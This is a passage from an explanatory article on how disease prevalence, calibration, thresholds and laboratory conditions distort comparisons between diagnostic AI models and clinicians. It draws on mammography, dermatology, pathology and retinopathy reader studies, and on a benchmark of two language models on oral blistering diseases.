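| 53 to 891 | Model |
| Above 891 | Call everybody positive |

The number of false positives people will accept to find one more case varies greatly with the condition. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between a standard CT scan of the bowel and a hypothetical one with sensitivity 10 percentage points higher but lower specificity. For cancer, the median participant accepted 2,250 extra false positives per extra case found (4,250 among patients and 1,250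 among professionals). For polyps, growths that may later become cancerous, the median was 6. At 1% prevalence, the break-even is 53, so the median for cancer is far above it and the median for polyps is far below.

It would be a mistake to take the cancer rate of 2,250 too literally. It is also above 891, so in the invented example it would justify skipping the scan and sending everyone for a colonoscopy. The participants had heard that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in one patient in 500, so the rate implies four or five perforations for each extra cancer. Also, 27 of the 72 patients in the analysis accepted even the lowest specificity offered. The study is weaker evidence for any exact rate than for the general finding that people dread a missed cancer much more than a false alarm.

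The prevalence in the formula has to be the clinic's, whatever the value of R. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* also recommends this approach, calculating net benefit and then adjusting it for the difference in average risk between the study population and the people who will get the test.

### Correcting probabilities and thresholds

Many models return a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often cases are positive, so that 90% of the cases it scores at 90% are positive. Calibration on balanced data doesn't carry over to a clinic with 1% prevalence. Suppose that 100 cases in a balanced set get a score of 90%, and 90 of them are positive and 10 negative. The clinic has 99 negatives for every positive instead of one, so for the same 90 positives, the 10 negatives become 990. The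 true probability is then 90/1,080, or 8.3%.

The general correction multiplies the odds by the change in the odds of disease. If π₀ is the prevalence in the data used for calibration and π is the prevalence in the clinic, then

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Here, multiplying the old odds (9) by the clinic's odds (1/99) and dividing by the balanced set's odds (1) gives new odds of 1/11, or a probability of 8.3%. The invented model's PPV is the same because a positive call from that model also multiplies the odds of disease by nine. With more than two possible diagnoses, the correction multiplies the probability of each by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives this rule from Bayes' theorem.

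The correction assumes that positives and negatives each look the same in the clinic as in the calibration data, and that only their proportions differ. Flores and colleagues call this label shift and think the assumption is reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the same signs wherever it occurs. The assumption fails if the balanced set had an unusual case mix.

A model's predicted probabilities depend on the prevalence in the data used to calibrate it, which may differ from the prevalence in the test set. A model calibrated at 1% prevalence and tested on a balanced subset will seem to greatly underestimate risk, because 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 8.3% will be positive. This discrepancy results from the sampling and is not a reason to recalibrate the model before using it in the clinic.

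Thresholds need the same correction. On balanced data, a well-calibrated model is most accurate with a cut-off of 50%. At 1% prevalence, a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of 1%, so the same cut-off would flag everyone whose risk is above average. That makes sense only for someone who accepts 99 false alarms per extra case found. For someone who accepts R false alarms per extra case, the odds at the cut-off should be 99/R on the balanced scale. This gives a cut-off of 83% for 20 false alarms, and 99% for someone who only wants to maximise accuracy (R = 1).

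Raising the threshold lowers the model's sensitivity and raises its specificity. The invented model's 990 false alarms therefore depend partly on its threshold, and at a higher one it might beat the clinician at 1% prevalence or lose by less. We can't tell which from its results at a single threshold.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects on 30 medical image classification tasks, testing neural networks on balanced data and then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally got worse as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the balanced data did not work well on the imbalanced sets. Without recalibration, accuracy differed from its balanced-set value by as much as 18 percentage points and F1 by as much as 0.46. In a yes-or-no task,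 a ten-to-one ratio means a prevalence of about 9%, so these prevalence shifts are mild compared with those in screening.

Their remedy recalibrates the model using only an estimate of the clinic's prevalence, and it reduced the average penalty for errors by 25%. Few researchers seem to recalibrate. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

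Tuning a threshold to maximise F1 does not replace deciding how serious each type of error is. Baygin and colleagues ran a simulation with 10% prevalence that weighted a missed case 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. Of the five threshold rules they tried, the one that maximised F1 gave the highest total penalty, 474 units per 1,000 cases. A rule that required a sensitivity of at least 95% reduced this to 274.

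### Four diseases at 25% each

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much an even split can matter when there are more than two diagnoses. This benchmark tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3, but no clinicians, on 200 patients with autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth, 50 for each of four diseases. The models received each patient's photograph and clinical history and had to choose one of the four diseases. The reference standard was biopsy and antibody staining, which the models did not see.

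Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 10.3. With several diagnoses, accuracy is the average of the sensitivities for each disease, weighted by how common the disease is:

| | Claude | Gemini | Share in benchmark | Share in an illustrative clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pemphigus vulgaris | 92% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
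| Mucous membrane pemphigoid | 100% | 84% | 25% | 25% |
| Bullous pemphigoid | 100% | 100% | 25% | 45% |
| Linear IgA bullous dermatosis | 76% | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Accuracy in benchmark | 92.0% | 86.0% | | |
| Accuracy in illustrative clinic | 96.8% | 94.0% | | |

In the illustrative clinic, both models score higher and the gap narrows to 2.8 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 6.0 that includes zero. Much of Claude's lead came from linear IgA disease, which makes up a quarter of the benchmark but only a twentieth of this clinic. The clinic instead has more bullous pemphigoid, on which neither model made a mistake. A second illustrative mix gave a gap of 3.2 points, and its interval also included zero.

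Predictive values change as well. In the benchmark, Claude answered "linear IgA" 40 times and was right 38 times, a PPV of 95%. Both errors were in patients with pemphigus vulgaris. Reweighting those counts to the illustrative clinic's case mix lowers the PPV to 79%, but this estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only two errors.

Abou-Bakr and colleagues describe their predictive values as benchmark estimates that do not apply to any population, and they note that the alternative mixes are illustrations that do not come from a disease registry. They also write that a study without clinicians can't show that a model matches or exceeds expert judgment, and they ask for tests on patients in realistic proportions. Such a test would need to include people with none of the four diseases, because many people who come to a clinic with a sore mouth have none of them. Reweighting can't supply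 this group because everyone in the benchmark had one of the four diseases.

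## Do clinicians read differently when half the cases are positive?

The arithmetic above held sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changed. That is realistic for a model with a fixed threshold, but a radiologist who has just seen three cancers in six mammograms may well read the seventh differently. The prevalence effect is the change in readers' decisions caused by how common positive cases are, or how common the readers think they are.

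Clinicians reading a set in which half the cases are positive usually find a larger share of the cancers than clinicians do at work, but they also raise more false alarms. It is harder to establish how much of this difference comes from the prevalence itself.

### Why a reader might change

Signal detection theory assumes that every image gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. In the simplest version, the evidence follows one bell curve among negative cases and another of the same width among positive cases, and the reader calls an image positive if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the reader can tell positives from negatives. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, so a reader with a high c needs a lot of evidence before calling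 anything positive. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(Se) − z(1 − Sp)

c = −[z(Se) + z(1 − Sp)]/2

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A criterion shift is a change in c while d′ stays the same.

The best cut-off depends on prevalence (π) and on R, the number of false alarms that are worth accepting to find one more case. Net benefit is highest for a reader who calls an image positive whenever its appearance is at least (1 − π)/(πR) times as likely in a positive case as in a negative one. In the bell-curve model, this means

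c = ln[(1 − π)/(πR)]/d′.

Take an invented reader with a d′ of 2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92:

| | Best criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% prevalence, R = 50 | 0.34 | 74% | 91% |
| 50% prevalence, R = 50 | −1.96 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 50% prevalence, R = 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

A reader who still thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms would do best in a balanced set by calling nearly every case positive. Real readers don't go that far. No patient depends on their answers in a reader study, so they may treat all errors as equally bad, as in the last row. Even then, sensitivity is higher and specificity lower than in the first row, although the readers' skill hasn't changed.

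Psychologists who study visual search have a second explanation, that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that when targets are rare, people give up the search earlier and also demand more evidence before they report a target. Eye-tracking supports the idea that they give up earlier, since people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look directly at the target. Some of the misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing the "absent" key, but the effect remains when researchers allow for these.

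The two explanations imply different effects on d′. A pure criterion shift leaves d′ and AUC unchanged, because the reader has fewer misses but more false alarms. A reader who stops looking early doesn't see some of the evidence, so d′ should be lower in the clinic than in a balanced set.

### The same 100 mammograms, read twice

The most direct test is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a 2013 experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe. They chose 50 mammograms with a visible cancer and 50 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Radiologists had missed some of the 50 cancers, which another screening exam detected a year or two later.

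Over nine months, the researchers inserted these cases into the ordinary screening work of a hospital practice, under fictitious names and with made-up records. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who learned it was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. None of them reported recognising an inserted case before then. The inserted cases raised the share of cancers in the workflow from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a single session.

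The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Their false alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. If each reader independently misses 12% of cancers, all six will find a given cancer 46% of the time, so seven out of 15 is about what one would expect for cancers of ordinary difficulty. Most of the cancers missed in the clinic therefore don't seem to have been exceptionally hard to see.

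Evans and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. In both settings, earlier mammograms were available for comparison in 46% of the cases. The pattern was the same when they used only the clinical readings by the six radiologists who took part in both phases, and when they removed cases that the same person had read twice. But they could not separate the effect of prevalence from that of the laboratory setting. Everyone in a working clinic would notice if half the cases were positive, and a laboratory experiment with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal mammograms.

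### 758 mammograms from Karolinska

Researchers in Sweden made a larger comparison using screening mammograms taken at Karolinska University Hospital between 2010 and 2013. They selected 379 women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of the exam and 379 who remained healthy. The hospital's records contained the original screening decisions, which two radiologists had made independently, with a consensus discussion if either saw something suspicious. Three breast radiologists then followed the same procedure for the study. The researchers did not tell them what proportion of the women had cancer.

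| | Original screening | Reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 232 of 379 (61%) | 307 of 379 (81%) |
| Healthy women not recalled | 373 of 379 (98%) | 255 of 379 (67%) |

The study radiologists recalled 75 more women with cancer than the original screeners had, but they also recalled 124 healthy women, compared with six originally. That was a third of the healthy women in the study, too high a recall rate for any screening programme.

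The researchers think the readers gradually realised how many cancers there were and subconsciously moved their operating point. This is plausible, but totals for the whole set can't show whether the change was gradual. Other enriched studies also provide some evidence against this explanation. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* re-examined several of them, and in the three largest, the scores readers gave abnormal cases fell as the session went on. If readers had been learning that abnormal cases were common, those scores should have risen, unless fatigue outweighed the learning.

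### VIPER: five mixtures of cases

Both of these studies compare two extremes. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, by Gallas, Chen and colleagues, examines what happens in between, using five laboratory sub-studies with different shares of cancers. The project, VIPER, used only mammograms of women with dense breasts, taken from DMIST, the trial that compared digital with film mammography. Twenty radiologists took part in each sub-study, and 43 overall. The researchers described the prevalence and the type of negative cases to the readers without giving exact counts.

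In three of the sub-studies, most negatives were mammograms that the trial's radiologists had considered normal or benign. In the other two, almost all negatives were suspicious cases for which those radiologists had requested further tests. In each cell below, the first figure is for digital mammography and the second is for film.

| | Cancers | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
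| DMIST trial, dense breasts | 0.8% | 57%, 44% | 91%, 90% | 0.78, 0.68 |
| VIPER, ordinary negatives | 10.6% | 68%, 69% | 61%, 59% | 0.70, 0.73 |
| VIPER, ordinary negatives | 26.6% | 72%, 73% | 59%, 57% | 0.72, 0.73 |
| VIPER, ordinary negatives | 45.6% | 75%, 77% | 53%, 55% | 0.71, 0.74 |
| VIPER, suspicious negatives | 26.1% | 71%, 75% | 41%, 41% | 0.65, 0.68 |
| VIPER, suspicious negatives | 45.2% | 75%, 79% | 36%, 36% | 0.63, 0.68 |

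Among the sub-studies with ordinary negatives, a higher share of cancers went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, while AUC hardly changed, which is the pattern a criterion shift should produce. The negatives in the 45.6% set included slightly more suspicious cases than those in the 10.6% set, but that would explain only about one point of the eight-point fall in digital specificity. Making nearly all the negatives suspicious lowered specificity much more and also lowered AUC.

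The trend is small compared with the differences between individual readers, whose specificity ranged from below 10% to 80%. Gallas and colleagues call the trend moderate and note that it still needs a formal test across all five sub-studies.

VIPER also failed to reproduce DMIST's main finding for these women, that digital mammography had a clearly higher AUC than film. In VIPER the difference was not significant, and film's AUC was slightly higher each time. Prevalence is an unlikely cause, since the result was similar at all three levels. Gallas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences in the statistical analysis and in the image processing. They did not have the trial's original processing software, and nobody had calibrated the monitors.

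### How much of the change is due to prevalence?

The gap in specificity between DMIST and VIPER is too large for prevalence alone to explain. Specificity was about 90% in DMIST but only about 60% in the VIPER sub-study with the fewest cancers. Raising the share of cancers from that sub-study's level to 45.6% lowered specificity by only a further eight percentage points for digital images and four for film.

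The first step does raise the odds of cancer more than the second, about 15-fold from the trial to the 10.6% set compared with about sevenfold from there to the 45.6% set. In the bell-curve model, the best criterion depends on the logarithm of these odds, so for a given d′ the first step should move the criterion about 1.4 times as far as the second. For digital mammography, it moved more than three times as far. Something else about the laboratory must have made the readers quicker to recall women.

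The same formulas give d′ and the criterion for each setting:

| | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted mammograms, clinic | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Same mammograms, laboratory | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| Karolinska, original screening | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Karolinska, reader study | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| DMIST, digital | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| VIPER, digital, 10.6% cancers | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| VIPER, digital, 45.6% cancers | 0.75 | −0.30 |

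The criterion is lower in the laboratory every time. Within VIPER, where the setting stayed the same, d′ did not change. Between clinic and laboratory, however, d′ also changed, rising in the 2013 experiment and falling at Karolinska. If the radiologists in the 2013 experiment had only shifted their criterion, raising their sensitivity to 88% would have raised their false alarm rate to 42%, but it was 27%. At Karolinska, a shift in criterion alone that raised sensitivity to 81% would have reduced specificity from 98% to 94%, but it fell to 67%.

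The rise in d′ in the 2013 experiment is consistent with people searching more thoroughly when cancers are common. It could also be chance, because the clinical figure comes from one reading of each of 100 cases and has a standard error of about 0.28. The Karolinska drop is too large to be chance, though part of it could come from assuming that both bell curves have the same width. The two Karolinska operating points would lie on a single ROC curve if the evidence varied almost three times as widely among the cancers as among the healthy women. That is a large difference, but not an absurd one for a group that includes both obvious tumours and cancers nobody could have seen at the time.

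There are more ordinary reasons for d′ to fall. The study radiologists at Karolinska had no earlier mammograms and no information about previous biopsies or symptoms. They were also different people from the original screeners, and there were only three of them. In VIPER, too, the readers had no earlier images, while the radiologists in the trial did. An earlier mammogram often shows that a suspicious-looking patch has been there unchanged for years, so without one a careful reader will recall more healthy women. This would reduce specificity at any prevalence. (Gur and colleagues measured the broader difference between laboratory and clinical reading in 2008, and the next section takes it up.)

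Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, analysed 967 X-rays that 26 junior doctors had interpreted during their normal work in a British emergency department. A radiographer had looked at each X-ray first and put a red dot on it if it seemed abnormal. The doctors knew that a red dot meant a higher chance of an abnormality, but not how much higher. Of the X-rays with a dot, 77% were abnormal, compared with 13% of those without one.

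The doctors' sensitivity was 96% for X-rays with a dot and 78% for those without, while their specificity was 56% with a dot and 92% without. The diagnostic odds ratios were nearly identical, at 37 and 36, as would be expected if only the doctors' threshold had changed. Willis concludes that a change of threshold was probably the main cause, but that severity almost certainly contributed, because radiographers are more likely to put a dot on an obvious fracture than on a subtle one. Still, the study shows that a large change in operating point can occur during real patient care.

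### Experiments that found no effect, or the opposite one

Some researchers have changed the prevalence, or what readers believed about it, and found no change in accuracy. In 2003, Gur's group had 14 readers interpret chest images at five levels of prevalence and could not detect any effect on AUC. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues changed only what readers were told about prevalence. Twenty-two experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest radiographs twice, and 15 of the images were abnormal. Before each reading, the researchers told them that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal, or told them nothing. The ROC results did not differ significantly.

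These findings contradict only part of the prevalence effect, although they are often set against all of it. A pure criterion shift leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so the AUC should stay flat. The findings do count against the idea that expecting more disease makes readers better at finding it. Reed and colleagues also tracked eye movements and found that the radiologists looked at more points in each image, and for longer, when they expected more abnormalities. In *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which combined this experiment with a similar one, the average time on a normal film rose from 8–10 seconds at the lowest stated prevalence to 17–18 seconds at the highest. The visual-search account predicts this longer search, but it brought no measurable gain in accuracy, though a small gain would have been easy to miss with only 30 films.

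AUC can also change with prevalence. Gallas and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Egglin and Feinstein compared radiologists' readings for blood clots in the lungs at 20% and 60% prevalence and found significant differences in AUC, sensitivity and specificity.

In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) re-examined the 2003 data and found that readers were, on average, more confident that an abnormality was present when prevalence was lower. The difference was similar for positive and negative cases. Evans and colleagues cite this as consistent with a criterion shift. It does look like one, but in the opposite direction to what we would expect, since readers should become more reluctant to report a finding when it is rare.

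One possible explanation comes from experiments by Levari's team, described by Lyu and colleagues, in which people judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. When blue dots became rare and participants got no feedback on their answers, they started to call more of the purple dots blue. With feedback, people instead become stricter about rare targets. Most reader studies give no feedback, so clinicians in them could in principle drift in either direction.

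Lyu and colleagues tested this with medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, who classified images of white blood cells as normal or as blasts, a possible sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the researchers cut the share of blasts from 50% to 20% without telling the participants. With feedback after every answer, the 21 professionals in the analysis became more reluctant to report a blast. Without feedback, their reluctance did not change significantly. Those who started without feedback were also fairly reluctant from the beginning, even though half the cells were blasts, possibly because of expectations from their work.

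If radiologists behaved the same way, those in an ordinary reader study might keep much of their clinical criterion, at least for a while. The readers at Karolinska apparently did not, though they had neither feedback nor information about the prevalence. The difference may lie in the images, because some cancers are so obvious that a radiologist can tell without feedback that there are many of them.

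### Should researchers tell the readers the proportion?

In the 2026 study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the six radiologists were told that about half of the lesions were malignant. The paper argues that this reduces the risk that undisclosed enrichment will distort the readers' thresholds.

Telling readers about prevalence may replace one distortion with another, because they respond to what they hear. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists searched the same 47 chest radiographs for signs of cancer, with different expectations of how many they would find. Lyu and colleagues summarise the result as lower specificity when readers expected more cancers, with no significant change in sensitivity. In an earlier experiment with the same type of blood cells, Trueblood's team gave professionals no feedback but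 announced the proportion of blasts before each block of images. The professionals also became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts were rare.

Without the software, the radiologists in the ultrasound study had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 64.0%, which gives a criterion of about −0.6, further towards calling cases positive than in any of the mammography studies above. These were diagnostic exams of lumps that somebody already wanted to investigate, so it would be wrong to attribute this to disclosure. The study's patient table lists 46 of the 129 benign lesions as BI-RADS category 4, which usually leads to a biopsy. If those categories come from the original clinical reports, as seems likely, the clinic's own specificity on these lesions was also about 64%. Clinicians used to a high cancer rate have less reason than screening radiologists to change their habits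 for a balanced set.

Nor did the shared information make the six radiologists agree on a threshold. Their individual specificities ranged from 41% to 76%.

Telling readers the prevalence seems better than leaving each of them to guess, mainly because it is then clear what they believed when they gave their answers. Neither approach keeps readers at their clinical operating point, as Karolinska shows for readers who aren't told. Researchers who disclose a 50% prevalence should therefore not present the resulting sensitivity and specificity as those of clinicians in practice.

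### What this does to the comparison with a model

Suppose a company sets its model's threshold for ordinary screening, and the model performs exactly like the original Karolinska screeners, with 61% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The two are then equal in the clinic. In the balanced reader study, the model's figures stay the same, but the radiologists' change to 81% sensitivity and 67% specificity. The radiologists will seem far better to anyone who cares mainly about missed cancers, but the model will seem better on accuracy, by 80% to 74%.

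The accuracy result reverses with the figures from the 2013 experiment. A model that matched the radiologists in the clinic would have 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so its accuracy on the balanced set would be 75%. Radiologists from the same practice scored 80.5% in the laboratory. We should therefore expect readers to look more sensitive and less specific on a balanced set than they are at work, but their overall accuracy may go up or down depending on what else changed.

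Plotting the model's whole ROC curve solves part of the problem. If the readers have only shifted their criterion, their dots move along their own curve, and a model with the same curve will still match them. Plotting the curve doesn't help if d′ has changed. In the bell-curve model, a deep learning model that equals the Karolinska screeners would reach 98% sensitivity at the study radiologists' specificity of 67%. The radiologists' dot, at 81% sensitivity, would lie 17 points below the curve, and the figure would appear to show a decisive win for a model that has no advantage in practice.

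The readers' points on the ROC plot also sit at around 67% specificity, whereas screening at Karolinska took place at 98%. A model that is ahead at 67% may be behind at 98%, because ROC curves can cross. Researchers sometimes set the model's threshold to match the readers' specificity in the study, which makes the two sensitivities easy to compare. A clinic that kept a threshold with 67% specificity would recall about one in three healthy women.

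Studies of AI assistance can also mislead, even though both arms use the same balanced set. The Karolinska researchers repeated their reader study six weeks later with a commercial AI system, whose threshold they had set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. After seeing the software's output, the two readers changed 168 calls from positive to negative and six from negative to positive. The 19-point rise in specificity could overstate the software's benefit, because the original screeners had a specificity of 98% without it.

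## What do clinicians lose when they read outside the clinic?

A reader study differs from a clinic in more than prevalence. The laboratory effect is the whole difference between clinicians' performance in an experiment and their performance on the same cases at work, so it also reflects everything that researchers leave out when they turn a patient into a test case.

| At work | In a typical reader study |
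|---|---|
| The patient's history, symptoms and physical examination | Often nothing, sometimes age and sex |
| Earlier images of the same patient | Often none, as at Karolinska and in VIPER |
| Further views, scans or laboratory tests | An answer from whatever is on the screen |
| A colleague to ask, or an official second reader | Usually one person working alone |
| Textbooks, guidelines and search engines | Seldom available and sometimes forbidden |
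| Familiar software and a calibrated monitor | Sometimes a laptop without zoom, as in the study by Güzel and colleagues |
| Extra time for a hard case | Dozens or hundreds of cases in a few sittings |
| The option to wait, repeat the scan or refer the patient | A forced answer |
| Responsibility for a patient | No consequences for anyone |

Not all of these losses make readers perform worse. Readers in a laboratory also have no phone calls or waiting patients, and some people concentrate better without them. Few clinicians have unlimited time at work either.

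### Reading an image and diagnosing a patient

A reader study that shows the model and the clinicians a single image tests which of them reads that image better. Patients and hospitals usually care more about which of them diagnoses the patient better, and the answer can be different.

Take an invented clinician whose ability to tell positives from negatives (d′) is 1.5 with the image alone. Suppose that the history and examination provide independent evidence worth a d′ of 1.0. In the bell-curve model, independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the clinician's total is √(1.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.8. An invented model gets 1.7 from the image:

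| | Image alone | Image and history |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | d′ 1.5, AUC 0.86 | d′ 1.8, AUC 0.90 |
| Model | d′ 1.7, AUC 0.89 | d′ 2.0, AUC 0.92 |

The model reads the image better than the clinician does, and a study of the image alone measures only that comparison, shown in the first column. But if the clinic's software accepts only images, the clinic must choose between the model at 0.89 and the clinician, who also has the history, at 0.90. The bottom right cell, where the model is ahead again, assumes that someone builds a model that can use the history as well as the clinician does.

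### Nine radiologists and their own mammograms

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues measured how radiologists' decisions differed between the clinic and the laboratory. Nine experienced radiologists used the rating scale for screening mammograms to rate images they had read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had read before. Both sets were enriched with cancers. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions about which women to recall with the original clinical decisions on the same images.

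On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = .035). They also differed less from one another there (P < .01).

Unlike the Karolinska comparison, this one followed the same people from one setting to the other. It still can't separate the effect of prevalence from the effects of everything else in the table, and nine readers are too few to estimate the general size of the difference with much precision. The 2013 experiment with inserted mammograms also showed that the effect doesn't always go in this direction.

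A model that receives the same image files in the laboratory and the clinic has no laboratory effect, so a drop in clinicians' performance in the laboratory inflates the model's advantage. Performance also varies more among readers in the laboratory, which makes the weakest members of a panel easier to beat, although their performance in the clinic may be much closer to their colleagues'.

### Giving the clinical information back

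A more informative experiment changes one condition and keeps the rest the same. Haenssle and colleagues (2018) did roughly this in *Man against machine*, a well-known early comparison of a neural network with doctors. They asked 58 dermatologists from 17 countries to judge 100 skin lesions, 20 of them melanomas and 80 harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw only a dermoscopic image, a magnified photograph of the lesion. Four weeks later, they judged the same lesions again with a close-up photograph and clinical information about the patient.

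| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, dermoscopic image only | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Dermatologists, with the extra information | 88.9% | 75.7% |

The rise in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. The network had only the dermoscopic images. Its specificity was 82.5% at the dermatologists' level of sensitivity, so the dermatologists closed 4.4 points of an 11.2-point gap when they got the extra information. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because they all got the extra information on the second reading.

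The same group ran a larger study in 2020, with 96 dermatologists, a commercial network and 100 lesions, 40 of them malignant. This time the extra information changed the conclusion. When the dermatologists decided how to manage each lesion from the dermoscopic image alone, their sensitivity was 89.0%, and the network outperformed them. With the extra information, their sensitivity rose to 94.1% while their specificity stayed at about 80%, and the difference from the network was no longer significant. Both networks are now old, so the dermatologists' gains from the extra information are more likely to carry over to current comparisons than the networks' scores.

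Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies and found that readers were generally more accurate when they had clinical information. Readers with this information mostly found more disease without raising more false alarms.

Clinical history does not always make readers more accurate. In a 1997 experiment by Elmore and colleagues, ten radiologists read mammograms with and without the woman's clinical history. The history changed how suspicious they were but did not make them more accurate overall. This may be because some histories help readers find an abnormality, while others mainly change how likely disease is. "Pain at the base of the thumb" shows a radiologist where to look for a fracture, which should raise d′. "Her mother had breast cancer" makes cancer more likely without pointing to any part of the image,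 so a reader who uses it only to become more suspicious of everything will mostly shift the criterion. If so, readers should lose more from a missing history when they are investigating a symptom than when they are screening healthy people.

### Two hours or thirty

The CAMELYON16 challenge gives an idea of how time pressure can affect clinicians' readings. Teams built software that searched digital images of lymph node slides for breast cancer that had spread there. In 2017, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues published a comparison of the software with pathologists on a test set of 129 slides, 49 of them with cancer.

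Eleven pathologists read the slides in an exercise meant to simulate routine work, with a flexible limit of two hours for the whole set, or less than a minute per slide. Another pathologist had no time limit and took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pathologists with a time limit (mean) | 0.810 | 62.8% | 98.5% |
| 1 pathologist without a time limit | 0.966 | 93.8% | 98.7% |
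| Best algorithm | 0.994 | – | – |

The best algorithm's AUC was 0.184 higher than that of the hurried readers, but only 0.028 higher than that of the unhurried pathologist. Most of the cancer deposits the hurried readers missed were very small, as one would expect at that speed.

Time may not explain the entire difference, because this one pathologist might have beaten the other eleven at any speed. Fourteen minutes per slide isn't a realistic working pace either, so ordinary pathologists at work probably perform somewhere in between. At work, a pathologist who is unsure about a slide can also order a special stain that makes cancer cells stand out, which none of the twelve could do.

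### One photograph out of a full examination

A 2026 study of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born too early, gives an extreme example of missing information. An important sign of the disease is plus disease, in which the blood vessels at the back of the eye become wide and twisted. Doctors use this sign to decide whether a baby needs treatment to save its sight. They normally look at several photographs of both eyes, because babies move and many of the pictures come out dark, blurred or off-centre.

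In Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026), *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, an ophthalmologist labelled each case after looking at all the available images, and every photograph was given its case's label. Two ophthalmologists then graded 30 single photographs, 18 from cases with plus disease and 12 from cases without it. They saw no other photographs of the same baby.

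| | Ophthalmologist 1 | Ophthalmologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plus-labelled photographs graded healthy | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Plus-labelled photographs graded borderline | 3 | 1 |
| Plus-labelled photographs graded plus | 1 | 0 |
| Other photographs graded healthy | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Even if "borderline" counts as a positive answer, the two specialists agreed with the label on only 16 and 13 of the 30 photographs, fewer than the 18 that someone would have matched by answering "plus disease" every time.

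Both ophthalmologists graded consistently, giving each of the ten repeated photographs the same grade both times. They were also confident when they graded plus-labelled photographs healthy, with average confidence of 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5. Most likely, many of these photographs don't show the disease, although the full set of images did. Kian Ara and colleagues describe one that both ophthalmologists graded healthy with full confidence, although the examination it came from had led to a diagnosis of plus disease.

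The study doesn't measure how much accuracy the two readers would regain with the full examination, because they never graded the full sets. Each original label also came from a single ophthalmologist, so part of the disagreement may come from the original grader being more lenient than the two readers.

Neural networks did much better against the same kind of label. The best one had an AUC of 0.929 on 98 photographs, although these came from only eight infants. Both ophthalmologists graded the same 26 of the 30 photographs healthy, but another network predicted plus disease in 13 of them. That network may have picked up subtle changes in the vessels that specialists can't see, but Kian Ara and colleagues point out that it may instead have relied on lighting, camera-related features or the general appearance of the retina. The labels can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because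 they record the diagnosis of the case and not what is visible in the photograph.

The networks had also trained on single photographs, each labelled with the result of the examination it came from, so they were tested on the task they had learned. Ophthalmologists rarely have to infer the result of an examination from a single photograph in their normal work.

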